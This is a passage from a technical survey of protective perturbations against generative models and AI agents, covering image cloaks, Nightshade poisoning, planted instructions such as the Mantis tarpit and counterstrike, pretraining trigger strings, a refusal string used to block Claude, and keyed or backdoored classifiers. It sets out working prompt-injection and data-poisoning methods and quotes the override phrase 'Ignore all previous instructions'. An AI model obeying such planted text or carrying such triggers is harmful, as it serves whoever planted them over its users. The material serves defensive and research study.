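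Le and colleagues tested protection on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 people from each of two collections of celebrity photos, using four protected photos per person. In the VGGFace2 collection, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face rose from 7% to 63%, and a score for how closely the remaining faces matched the person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect was much smaller in the other collection, CelebA-HQ, where the share without a detectable face rose from 10% to 31% and the score fell from 0.68 to 0.50. Forty volunteers also looked at sets of six pictures generated from VGGFace2 photos. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it. The number showing the right person fell less, from 3.70 to 1.16, so about one picture in five was still recognisable.

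Clean photos weakened the protection quickly. With one clean photo among the four, 50% of the generated pictures had no detectable face. That share fell to 29% with two clean photos and to 8% with three, practically the same as without protection. Partial protection is less useful for faces than for the artistic styles rated in the Glaze evaluation, because a generated face can look flawed and still harm the person it resembles.

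Ordinary image processing was the other weakness. After JPEG compression at quality 70, only 19% of generated pictures lacked a face. MetaCloak addresses this by blurring, flipping and cropping the protected photos at random during optimisation. It also avoids depending on a single surrogate. The program prepares five surrogates that have trained on clean photos for different lengths of time, because a perturbation has to work both early and late in the user's training. It then repeats the following round 4,000 times:

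1. Choose one of the surrogates and copy it.
2. Train the copy for one step on the current protected photos, to look ahead at how they would change the model.
3. Alter the photos at random and calculate how their pixels should change to increase the copy's denoising error.
4. Update the perturbations within the budget of 11/255 and train the chosen surrogate itself on the protected photos.

Liu and colleagues again used 50 people per collection and a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but blurred and cropped the photos before training. On VGGFace2, a face detector's average confidence was 0.90 for pictures from a model trained on unprotected photos, 0.88 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.43 with MetaCloak. Most of MetaCloak's gain came from its random alterations, which lowered the score to 0.52 on their own. Its pool of surrogates alone lowered the score to 0.79.

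Liu and colleagues also uploaded protected photos to Replicate, a commercial fine-tuning service. When the service retrained all the weights, the detection score fell from 98.9% to 21.8%. With LoRA, the photos caused only "some degradation". They suspect that LoRA overfits less to the perturbations because it trains fewer weights. This matters for protection because LoRA is popular and takes little compute. The protection method is also slow, taking about three hours on a graphics card in the original setup.

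### A retest and newer designs

The original evaluations used different models, pictures and scores, so their figures do not show which protection is strongest. In November 2026, Park and colleagues compared many of the protections under the same conditions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on the protected files exactly as released, using a perturbation budget of 12/255 and four pictures for each of 20 people and 20 artists. The face score multiplies the share of generated pictures that contain a face by the similarity of those faces to the person. The art score measures similarity to the artist's style. Lower scores mean stronger protection.

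| Protection | Time per picture | Face score | Art score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| AdvDM | 11 s | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 s | 0.331 | 0.330 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92 s | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| Mist | 11 s | 0.152 | 0.263 |
| PhotoGuard | 4 s | 0.151 | 0.254 |
| PDM | 1 s | 0.061 | 0.156 |
| PDM, less visible version | 1 s | 0.084 | 0.207 |

PhotoGuard, which was designed to stop edits, did better here than two methods that imitate fine-tuning. This is probably because LoRA does not change the encoder, just as DreamBooth did not in the Mist experiments, so an attack on the encoder keeps its effect. But when Liu and colleagues blurred the photos and retrained all the weights, PhotoGuard had no measurable effect and MetaCloak had the largest. A protector who cannot predict the user's method therefore cannot tell from either test which protection will work best.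 Attacks on the encoder may also stop working in the long run. Kang and colleagues point to CAT, a method that neutralises existing perturbations by also fine-tuning the encoder and decoder.

Park and colleagues propose PDM, a small diffusion model that generates a protective perturbation for each new photo in 50 denoising steps, without any optimisation for that photo. They first trained it to imitate perturbations from projected gradient descent, then continued training with the protective objective as the reward, applying light processing such as JPEG compression to the photos. PDM protects photos almost as well as the slower projected gradient descent, with a tenth of the computation.

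Much of PDM's strength comes from this objective, which pushes the denoiser's errors on all protected pictures in one direction. Let r be the denoiser's error on the protected picture and r_T its average error on a chosen target picture. PDM then solves

maximise ⟨r, r_T⟩ / ‖r_T‖, with the usual limit on δ,

which measures how far r extends in the direction of r_T. An earlier method, ACE, minimised a squared distance to a target instead. Suppose the target error is (1, 0), and two perturbations produce the errors (1, 0) and (3, 0). The squared distances are 0 and 4, so this measure prefers the smaller error, although the larger one pushes the model further the same way. PDM's objective scores them 1 and 3. This may also explain a puzzling result in *Anti-DreamBooth*: versions that steered all photos towards one target should have worked better than the untargeted ones, but gave almost no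 protection.

PDM's figures come from automatic scores and an old generator, so they are limited evidence about current generators. At full strength, its perturbations were somewhat more visible than those of the other methods, but the less visible version still gave the second-best protection.

In *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) argue that perturbations computed for a single point in training become less effective as training continues. Their method, TAFAP, tries to steer the whole training process towards a chosen identity and visual pattern, so that the protector can recognise the result. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (Devulapally, 2025) perturbs the latent representation to make the changes less visible. *DLADiff* (2025) adds a second layer of protection against tools that imitate a person from a reference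 photo without fine-tuning. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) adapts MetaCloak to compressed files.

### Nightshade: corrupting what a model learns for a word

All the generator protections above are meant to spoil a model that someone fine-tunes on one person's pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) instead targets the general model that a company trains on pictures from across the web. If enough altered pictures of dogs enter the training data, the model draws cats when anyone asks for a dog. The damage affects every user of the model, including those who never wanted to copy an artist. Nightshade is meant to deter companies from ignoring creators who have opted out of training.

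A few pictures can affect a model trained on a huge dataset because each word appears in only a small share of the captions. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% of captions mention a dog and 0.04% contain the word "fantasy". Nightshade targets one such word. To make a model produce cats when asked for dogs, the program collects photos whose captions are most clearly about dogs. It then uses an open image generator to produce typical pictures of cats, and perturbs each dog photo so that its encoding resembles that of a cat picture. People still see a correctly captioned dog, but the model is trained on the features of a cat paired with the word "dog".

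The 2023 tests used one model trained from scratch on a million pictures and three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, each updated with 100,000 new pictures. An automatic classifier and 185 human participants judged the results. With 50 altered pictures for a word, 70% to 80% of the pictures generated for that word showed something else. With 200, more than 84% did. Glaze's perturbations needed about 800 pictures for the same purpose. With 200 altered pictures, prompts for the words most closely related to the targeted word also failed 94% of the time, while unrelated prompts failed 5% of the time. When the researchers targeted 250 words with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL became worse at generating pictures in general, and its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6.

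These doses are small partly because the training runs were small. If dogs are mentioned as often as in LAION-Aesthetic, an update with 100,000 pictures contains only about 100 captions that mention a dog, so adding 100 altered pictures with such captions would double the number. For the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that the number of altered pictures needed grew with the number of clean pictures related to the word, and averaged 2% of it. If that ratio held for a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, which has about 600,000 dog captions, corrupting that one word would take at least 12,000 altered pictures. A large group of artists or a film studio might manage this, but a single illustrator probably could not.

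The researchers trained or updated every model they tested, so the experiments do not show an effect on any production model. A company's data collection and filtering may differ greatly from theirs. Zhang and colleagues find that evidence on protective perturbations in general is scarce outside controlled benchmarks. Nightshade's makers argue that it can be useful even if a company learns to detect the altered pictures, because the company would then leave them out of its training data, as their owners wanted. For an artist who fears that a forger will fine-tune a model on twenty of her pictures, though, the relevant evidence is still that for Glaze and the other protections against fine-tuning.

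## Making language models and agents stop on protected text or photos

Unauthorised users often do not need to train a model. They can paste someone's blog post into a chatbot and ask it to guess the writer's income, or send an AI agent to copy a website. The protector then wants an already trained model to stop, or at least give a useless answer, when it reads the protected text or photo.

Text is harder to perturb than a picture because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter without anyone noticing. The protector has to replace characters or words, add text that people do not see, or publish a file whose underlying text differs from what appears on the screen.

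### Silent Guardian: ending the answer before it starts

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A special end token marks the answer as complete. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Guardian*, replace tokens in a text until the model is likely to pick the end token first, so that the user gets an empty answer. Their method solves

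minimise −log p(end | x̃),

where x̃ is the protected text and p(end | x̃) is the probability that the end token comes first after it. At a probability of 5% the loss is 3.0, and at 80% it is 0.22. There is no budget in brightness levels. Instead, the method lets a token give way only to tokens that the model represents in a similar way, which usually means a related word or another spelling.

Projected gradient descent does not work here, because a program cannot move a token a small step in some direction. The gradient still shows which replacements look promising, so the program combines it with trial and error. Each round has four steps:

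1. For every token in the text, list the ten tokens with the most similar representations.
2. Use the gradient to keep the five that seem likely to lower the loss most.
3. Build 1,024 versions of the text, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these lists.
4. Run the model on all the versions and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues ran 15 rounds per text, which took 13 to 15 minutes on a workstation graphics card. They tested LLaMA and two models fine-tuned from it, Vicuna and Guanaco, each with 7 billion parameters. The success rate is the probability of the end token. Across 80 short prompts, the average rate for each of nine kinds of task ranged from 63% to 100% on Vicuna and from 22% to 65% on LLaMA. Vicuna was an easy target because the end token usually ranked second or third before the researchers changed anything.

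People almost always tell a chatbot what to do with a text they give it, so the researchers added requests such as "Summarize the preceding text." to protected passages from a novel. The table shows the results for 120-token passages, with three different requests in each position.

| Model | Characters changed | Success, text alone | Success, request before the text | Success, request after the text |
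|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6% | 82% | 43–46% | 37–56% |
| LLaMA | 6% | 69% | 31–37% | 12–25% |
| Guanaco | 7% | 68% | 27–36% | 22–52% |

Zhao, Chen and colleagues call the remaining protection relatively high, but a user can ask again and may get an answer, because chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random. If the protection had a 46% chance of working on each attempt for every passage, at least one of three attempts would produce an answer 90% of the time. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also block the end token at the start of an answer, which is an ordinary setting in text-generation software.

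Protection works better when the protector can guess the request. When the researchers optimised short passages for five rewriting requests, the success rate on Vicuna averaged 81% over 100 other rewriting requests. A novelist worried about paraphrasing could use this method, but the result gives little evidence of how well it would work against requests for a summary or a translation.

Fifteen replacements damage a short passage more than a long one because they change a larger share of it. In the short prompts, the method changed 21% to 46% of the characters. Some changes only swapped a capital letter or a look-alike symbol, but others were plain errors, such as "grat attitude" for "gratitude" and "comp sell" for "compelling". A version that used a second language model to pick replacements produced smoother text but altered the meaning, for instance by turning a science fiction film into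 an action comedy, so few writers would publish the output of either version.

The protection is also fragile. On Vicuna, deleting a random 5% of the words cut the success rate from 80% to 48%, and deleting 20% cut it to 15%. Changes computed on one of the three models and tested on another succeeded 16% to 46% of the time for passages of the same length, although all three models belong to one family. Models from other developers often split text into different tokens and have a different end token. The researchers did not test any closed models and describe making the protection work across them as a challenge for later research.

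### Planted instructions

A protector can also add new text instead of changing the existing text. Language models receive the user's request and the material they read as one stream of text, and they may follow an instruction in that material. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection* and usually treat it as an attack on the user. The owner of a page or server can use it as protection by planting an instruction for unauthorised models. A provider can also add defensive text to its own model's output.

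*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes such a defence, Mantis, for servers under attack by AI agents. In these agents, a language model plans the intrusion, runs commands and reads the server's replies, so the server's owner controls much of what the model reads.

Mantis runs decoys alongside the real services, such as a file server that lets anyone log in or a login page with an obvious flaw. When a visitor exploits a decoy, Mantis treats this as proof of bad intent and adds an instruction to its next reply. The instruction is worded as the next step of the intrusion and begins, for example, "Great, you've almost compromised the target." The researchers found this wording more effective than "Ignore all previous instructions" because it fits what the agent is already trying to do. Formatting codes hide the instruction from a person at a terminal,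 and comment tags hide it in a browser.

The instruction has one of two aims. The *tarpit* sends the agent into a fake file system that creates new folders, with names such as "credentials_dump", as long as the agent keeps opening them. None of the tested agents turned back. Listing thousands of folders at each level also raises the intruder's bill, since commercial models charge by the amount of text they read. The *counterstrike* gets the agent to open a connection that gives the protector control of the intruder's own machine. This raises legal and ethical problems that the tarpit avoids.

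The researchers tested three attack agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three practice servers. They chose very easy servers because Mantis has less time to distract an agent that finds the real weakness quickly. The agents broke into the servers in 60% to 100% of runs without Mantis, and in fewer than 3% with it. The defence achieved its aim in about 95% of runs. Most failures happened because the agent botched its attack on the decoy and moved on to a real service without receiving the instruction.

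An operator who expects Mantis can defeat much of this. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with nothing of value in it, limits what a counterstrike can reach. Software can also remove instructions hidden from people by deleting any text that a browser or terminal would not display. *WebMaze* (2026) points out that a scanner built to counter CHeaT, a 2025 defence that puts false vulnerability reports in a web page's comments, can remove all comments before its model reads the page.

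Operators can also tell their agents what a trap looks like. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites Rouxii, an attack agent that identified open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed typical signs, and in 19% without the list. These were published systems with known signs, so a decoy built for one server may be harder to spot. However, *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which agents kept acting on traps that they had described as traps.

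### Successors that need no obedience

Several designs from 2026 mislead the agent without giving it orders. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during the attack to suit what the agent has done so far. AgentTrap returns invented replies that build on one another. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a language model analyses a web application's source code in advance and plans decoys that fit it. Once a visitor reveals itself as an attacker, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Any successful exploit then affects only the copy, so the protector does not need to know the weakness beforehand.

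Say Shibboleth, by a team that includes two of Mantis's three authors, tries to identify the model behind an attack instead of stopping it. It withholds useful-looking information until the agent completes a task. For instance, a fake deployment service hands over credentials only after the agent writes a short record of the change it wants to make. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The researchers used these texts, along with the model names that agents entered when a service required one, to pick the right model out of 15 in about 90% of attacks. Agents told to give a false name could still be identified from their writing. The researchers say they changed approach because developers increasingly train and build their systems to resist planted instructions.

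### How often current models obey a web page

An ordinary website owner has less to work with than Mantis, because a visitor who only reads the page shows no sign of bad intent and isn't carrying out an attack that a planted instruction could continue. Many site owners plant instructions anyway. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web archive from October 2025, along with two search engines for internet-connected servers. They confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Others were hostile or self-serving, such as orders to praise a product.

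The researchers then picked 100 different instructions at random and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
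| The server's complete response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open models followed planted instructions most often, at 8% on plain text. The two closed models followed an instruction in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) and pointed out the planted text in about a quarter of the runs. Markup helps a model recognise a planted sentence by showing that it sits in a comment or in invisible type, whereas in plain text it looks like part of the article. Overlong pages stopped the models far more often than any instruction did, and most of the errors occurred because the code exceeded a model's input limit.

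The 0.6% rate is far below Mantis's 95% partly because the models are newer and partly because the task differs. Printing random numbers doesn't help a model summarise a page, but running a command that appears to finish the attack fits an attack agent's task. The web figures therefore don't show that current attack agents would ignore Mantis, though they do show that a line such as "Do not train on this content" offers little protection.

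The placement and wording of the instructions weaken this defence further. About half were in HTTP headers, the data a server sends before the page. A model receives those only as part of the complete response, and models obeyed least in that form. Site owners also copy from each other, and 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions found. A scraper can remove that share by filtering out those templates. Two thirds of the pages that the researchers could trace back a year already carried an instruction then, so scraper operators have plenty of time to list the templates.

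### Trigger strings

A *trigger string* is a sequence of characters that a model has learned to fail on. Unlike planted instructions, it works without the model having to follow a request, so the protector only has to paste the string into a page.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an outsider could teach a model such a reaction to a particular string by slipping documents into its training data. The paper lists copyright protection as one possible use. A publisher could put the string in its articles, so that a chatbot that looks one up to answer a question gives a ruined answer.

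They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the poisoned versions, 0.1% of the tokens came from invented chats in which the user's message contained the string and the assistant replied with random characters. They then turned the models into chatbots with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates good answers, and *direct preference optimisation*, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Neither stage's training data contained the string, but the finished chatbots still answered with gibberish in up to 100% of cases when the string was present, and behaved normally when it was absent.

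The reaction still survived both later stages when the researchers lowered the share of poisoned tokens to 0.001%, or one million out of 100 billion. However, gibberish is unusually easy to teach a model. A string meant to make the model comply with harmful requests no longer worked after the safety training, even with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned.

At the same rate, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would need 100 million poisoned tokens, about as much text as 1,000 long novels. Longer training might change the result, since the researchers used only about 5% of the data used to train the full version of their model. A protector would also need many site owners to agree on one string and publish it widely before a company collects its data. The company would then know which string to filter out. It could also discard the poisoned documents without knowing the string, since random characters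 look nothing like ordinary text.

A provider can build in a trigger far more easily, and Anthropic did so for software testing. In September 2025, its developer help page *Handle streaming refusals* listed a long string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check that their apps coped when the model stopped mid-answer.

Site owners soon began using the string to block Claude. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a personal blog in response to a flood of AI-generated spam. When someone asked Claude about one of these pages, the chat stopped with a notice that Claude's safety filters had flagged the conversation. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tag for computer code, not in headers or ordinary paragraphs. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so the string took effect only after a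 delay.

A reader commented under the post that Anthropic would remove the string from its documentation once it noticed. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* reports that the string stopped working as of May 2026. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists it, and advises developers to retry refused requests automatically on another Claude model. A future trigger would therefore have to work on the second model too.

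While it worked, the string was probably the most dependable text protection an ordinary site owner could get. It was free, barely changed the visible text and needed no surrogate model. But it stopped only Claude, and it depended entirely on Anthropic, which had never promised to keep it.

### ShieldFont: different text for people and programs

ShieldFont is a free web font that gives models the wrong text without interfering with the models themselves. *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) reported on it in July 2026. According to TechSpot, the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio developed it with Playtype, a type foundry in Copenhagen. The font uses glyph substitution, a standard feature that normally replaces typed characters with better-looking shapes, for example by joining an "f" and an "i". ShieldFont uses it to replace entire words, so a scraper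 that collects the page's code gets sentences full of wrong words. The code might contain "table" where the reader sees "river".

This defence depends on how a program reads the page rather than on a particular model failing, so better models do not weaken it as they weaken planted instructions. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* explains that a screenshot defeats it completely, because text recognition software can recover the real words from the image. Agents that operate a browser through screenshots also see the page as a person does. Distorting the letters as well would not help much, since current chatbots have little trouble reading text with odd fonts, colour noise and interfering lines.

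A scraper can also recover the text without a screenshot, because the font file contains the full list of substitutions and every visitor's browser has to download it. ShieldFont's makers demonstrated this reversal on their own font. They present the font as a deterrent that makes scraping more expensive, and do not claim that the false text would pass a company's quality filters or harm a model trained on it. Taking and reading screenshots requires far more computing, which is a real expense for someone who collects millions of pages with one simple program, but someone who wants one particular site can get around the font with a few minutes' work.

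Protecting text this way also causes problems for honest readers. Software that reads pages aloud to blind people generally relies on the underlying text, as do search engines and the copy function. A site could supply the real words to these tools separately, but a scraper could then read those words too.

### Photos that should not answer questions

Someone who asks a multimodal model about a photo may want to know where it was taken, who lives there or what the person in it does for a living. Even if the face is unrecognisable, a street sign or a school uniform can give the answer away. The condition that a protected photo has to satisfy therefore becomes wider. With a question q as a second input, it reads

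d(x, x̃) ≤ ε  and  F(g(x̃), q) ≠ y for every question q that would reveal y.

Suppose y is the town where a girl in a photo goes to school. A stranger can ask a model for the town directly, ask what is written on the bus behind her, or ask which country has pavements like these and narrow the answer down from there. The perturbation has to work against all of these questions, but the girl's grandmother may still want a model to describe the photo. False moderation would block both the stranger and the grandmother, because it makes a service reject the whole picture.

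In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe three methods for this use: VIP (2025), ReasonBreak (2026) and GeoShield (2026). Together they target two parts of a multimodal model. One is the visual encoder, which turns the photo into the numbers that the language model works with. If those numbers are wrong, the model answers every question about the photo from wrong evidence, much as PhotoGuard's encoder attack works for any prompt. The other is the chain of reasoning from small clues to a conclusion such as a location.

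Locations are hard to hide because a photo often contains several clues, and one may be enough. Suppose a photo has three clues, any of which would give away the town. A perturbation that hides each clue 80% of the time, independently of the others, would hide the town only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Zhang and colleagues expect agents to make this worse, because an agent can combine weak clues with a web search or with information it already has about the person. They recommend testing what the agent concludes or does, not only whether the model misreads the picture.

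All three methods fit the perturbation to the content of the photo and run before upload. VIP requires white-box access, so it suits a protector who knows which open model the stranger will use. Zhang and colleagues class ReasonBreak and GeoShield as black-box, so both rely on transfer. Transfer to commercial multimodal models can weaken quickly. M-Attack-v2 succeeded far less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o. A holiday photo can reveal someone's home or habits for years, so a perturbation tested on this year's models offers little assurance of lasting protection.

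AMK hides parts of a photo under masks that an authorised person can remove. It places the masks along the borders of the small squares into which a multimodal model divides a picture. It has the same white-box limit as VIP. DualTAP runs on the platform instead of the user's device. It alters images on their way to an agent so that the agent can still do its task but infers less about the people in them. Unlike the protection on a photo already posted, this protection can change when the models do, but it covers only images that pass through the platform.

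### CAPTCHAs against multimodal agents

A CAPTCHA protects a whole site rather than one photo, because a scraper has to get past it before it can collect anything. Ordinary CAPTCHAs no longer reliably separate people from models. *WebMaze* notes that automated systems can solve CAPTCHAs, while legitimate visitors are still inconvenienced by them. An *adversarial CAPTCHA* adds a perturbation to the puzzle so that a model misreads it but a person can still solve it.

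The usefulness of such a puzzle therefore depends on how often people solve it, how often agents solve it, and how many attempts the site allows. If people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and agents solve it 20% of the time, a site that allows one attempt turns away 10% of people and 80% of agents. With five attempts, nearly every person gets in, but so do 67% of agents (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the attempts are independent.

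Unlike the owner of a photo, the site's operator can see how visitors respond to its puzzles and replace them at any time, so learning to solve the current version doesn't give an agent permanent access. But new puzzles can't protect content that a scraper has already copied.

Some sites plant instructions for visiting AIs to reveal themselves, for example by including a certain word in their replies. Khodayari and colleagues found about 2,500 of these instructions, often in sign-up forms and forums. Most are invisible to people and so don't inconvenience them, but they catch only agents that obey. The comment form on Aphyr's blog has an extra field, labelled as a trap, with a request to leave it empty unless the visitor is a computer. This catches simple spam programs that fill in every field, but a language model can read the label and leave the field empty.

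## Perturbations applied by the owner of the model

The owner of a model may face a thief who copies the weights, a customer who asks a hosted model for forbidden help, or a competitor who trains its own model on the outputs. Unlike someone who protects a photo, the owner has full access to the model while designing the protection. On a hosted service, the owner also controls much of what goes into the model and everything that comes out.

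### Models that need a key

Most protective perturbations make a model fail, but a model's owner can also use a secret perturbation as a key, by training the model to work only on inputs that carry it. *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy* (Chen and Wu, 2018) proposed this for image classifiers. The protected model misclassifies clean images, much as an ordinary classifier misclassifies adversarial examples.

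The system consists of a small module that adds the perturbation δ to a picture x and a classifier that expects the result. In simplified form, training solves

minimise −log p(y | x + δ) + λ · p(y | x) + μ · ‖δ‖²,

where p(y | ·) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The first term rewards correct answers on pictures with the key, the second penalises correct answers on pictures without it, and the third keeps the perturbation small. The weights λ and μ set the balance. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% with or without the key, the first two terms add up to 0.11 + 0.9λ. If the probability without the key falls to 2%, they add up to 0.11 + 0.02λ.

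Chen and Wu tried three kinds of key. The simplest is a fixed random pattern that raises or lowers some pixels by a set amount. In the second, training optimises the pattern along with the model. In the third, a small network calculates a different perturbation for each picture. A fixed pattern is the easiest to steal, since it can be recovered from a single picture with and without the perturbation.

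*ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lists the accuracy of Chen and Wu's method on CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier labelled 90.74% of pictures correctly. The protected one labelled 90.61% correctly with the key and 0.78% without it. Random guessing would give 10%, so the protected model has to recognise the correct class to avoid it so reliably. A thief may be able to exploit that.

The owner could encrypt the whole model instead, but Wu and Chen argue in their patent application, *Anti-piracy Framework For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), that running millions of encrypted weights securely requires substantial resources. With an input key, only the small module needs secure hardware, for example inside a camera, and the classifier can run on ordinary machines.

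ActiveGuard uses the key as a login, so customers do not have to process every picture. Classifiers usually assign very high confidence to their labels for ordinary pictures and ordinary adversarial examples. Xue and colleagues therefore give each customer an adversarial example that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with unusually low confidence, such as "truck" at 30%. An extra layer at the end of the model checks for such a combination of class and confidence. If the layer finds one, the system reloads the model without the layer. Otherwise, the layer returns random labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.46% for authorised users and 10% for others. With ten classes, confidences between 10% and 50%, and a tolerance of one percentage point either way, the scheme can distinguish 200 customers.

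The login scheme of Xue and colleagues protects a hosted service but does little to protect a stolen model file. The login leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a thief who has them can delete the extra layer. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their models only to test whether a separate ownership mark in the weights survived. At most 0.1% of the forged logins they tested passed, but they assumed that the forger knew nothing about the scheme. Someone with the weights could compute a valid login the same way the owner does.

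Separate logins help against dishonest customers. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (2020), a survey, warns that schemes are vulnerable to collusion if they cannot tell users apart. If every customer has the same key, the owner cannot trace a leaked copy to a particular customer.

*AdvParams* (2021) describes perturbing a model's weights instead of its input. The owner alters a small number of weights in a finished model, which lowers its accuracy by up to 87.91 percentage points, and authorised users restore them. The images need no processing, but an authorised user who has restored the weights holds an ordinary model that can leak.

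### A thief who has the weights

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Authority Backdoor*, assume from the start that the thief has the complete file. Their key is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels derived from tiny manufacturing differences in one particular chip, so that only the device with that chip can produce it. During training, pictures with the patch keep their correct labels, and pictures without it receive a random wrong label. The loss for a batch of N pictures is

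(1/N) · [ Σ CE(f(x with key), correct label) + λ · Σ CE(f(x), random wrong label) ],

where f is the classifier and CE, the cross-entropy, is large when f gives the stated label a low probability.

To recover the key, the researchers played a thief who knows that a key exists but not what it looks like or where it goes. The thief searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which marks where the pattern covers the picture:

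minimise CE(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), correct label) + λ · ‖m‖₁.

The second term keeps the patch small. The thief needs the weights and some correctly labelled pictures, but not the chip. The table gives the results for one type of classifier, ResNet-18.

| Pictures | Ordinary model | With the key | Without the key | With the thief's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% |
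| CIFAR-100 | 76.35% | 69.90% | 13.74% | 68.41% |
| Traffic signs | 99.06% | 98.55% | 9.40% | 97.62% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.27% | 53.03% | 5.76% | 14.10% |

On the first three collections, the thief's key worked about as well as the real one. It failed on Tiny ImageNet with this classifier, but with the larger ResNet-50 it restored 47.53% out of 57.19%. Two existing tools for finding hidden triggers did much worse, recovering at most 37% on CIFAR-10, because they are designed to find a trigger that sends every picture to the same class. Testing only with such tools would have made the protection look much stronger than it was.

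A thief might not need a key. Training spreads the model's predictions over the wrong labels, which should leave the correct label with the lowest probability. A thief could easily try picking the class that the model ranks last, but the paper reports no test of this.

Yang and colleagues then hardened the model by adding strong random noise to all training pictures, so that a small, clean patch no longer unlocks it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 14.18% with the thief's key, no better than with no key, but accuracy with the real key fell to 78.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy with the real key fell to 18.52%, compared with 12.18% without any key, so paying customers would have little reason to use the model.

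The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that the model's answer does not change under any perturbation smaller than a certain size. The genuine key must be larger than that because it has to change the answer, so the guarantee does not cover a thief who uses a perturbation just as large. The researchers also reran the same attack instead of designing one for the noisy model.

The protection has been tested against only light fine-tuning. To resist fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues added a training stage that directly penalises correct answers on pictures without the key. They then fine-tuned a model trained this way on 100 clean pictures for ten rounds. Accuracy stayed below 1% without the key and at about 89.3% with it. However, a thief with only 100 labelled pictures is a weak opponent. Someone with 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures has little need to steal a model,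 since Huang and colleagues reached 84.3% accuracy by training a classifier from scratch on that many. The protection matters most against thieves who have between 100 and 10,000 pictures, and the test doesn't cover them.

All these models are small classifiers. The results show how an input key can work and how it can break, but they are poor evidence about large generators or language models.

### A password for a protected face

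The owner of a picture can use the same idea to choose who can use a protected face or style. *Adapter Shield* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with generators that copy a person or an artistic style from a single reference picture without any training. These generators use an image encoder's embedding of the picture alongside the text prompt. An earlier protection, IDProtector, disturbs the embedding for everyone, including people with permission.

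Adapter Shield works in two stages. The first stage trains two small networks, an encryptor and a decryptor. The encryptor takes an embedding e and a password P and produces a very different embedding. The decryptor reverses this if it receives the same password:

e′ = Enc(e, P) and Dec(e′, P) ≈ e.

Training also penalises the networks when a wrong password recovers the original, or when different passwords give similar results. In the second stage, the program perturbs the picture until the image encoder itself outputs something close to e′:

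minimise Σ [1 − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), e′ᵢ)], with every value of δ between −ε and ε,

where the sum runs over the encoders Eᵢ of the generators that the protector wants to stop. An unauthorised user who runs a generator on the protected portrait gets a different person. A permitted user passes the encoder's output through the decryptor with the password first.

Jia and colleagues tested 200 faces with a perturbation budget of 11/255 and 50 paintings with 21/255, using two generators for each. The scores measure similarity to the original, and unprotected pictures score 1. With one perturbation for both generators, faces scored 0.14 and 0.07, and paintings 0.12 and 0.27. Four protections designed against fine-tuning left the faces at 0.87 to 0.96, so a picture that resists fine-tuning may be almost unprotected against these generators. Only 7% to 19% of the faces generated from protected portraits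 looked abnormal, so the method hinders impersonation but usually does not spoil the generated picture.

With the correct password, the decryptor restored face embeddings to a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 and painting embeddings to 0.92 to 0.93. These figures measure only the two networks, and permitted users may get less exact results from protected pictures. The optimisation stops at a similarity of 0.75 for faces and 0.65 for paintings, so a protected picture reproduces its encrypted embedding only approximately.

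JPEG compression is a problem for both groups. At quality 90, a mild setting, similarity rose to between 0.37 and 0.39 for faces and to almost 0.7 for paintings when the perturbation targeted one encoder at a time. The compressed file no longer produces the encrypted embedding, so the password may also stop working properly. Someone who posts the picture on a website that compresses uploads would have to give permitted users the original protected file some other way.

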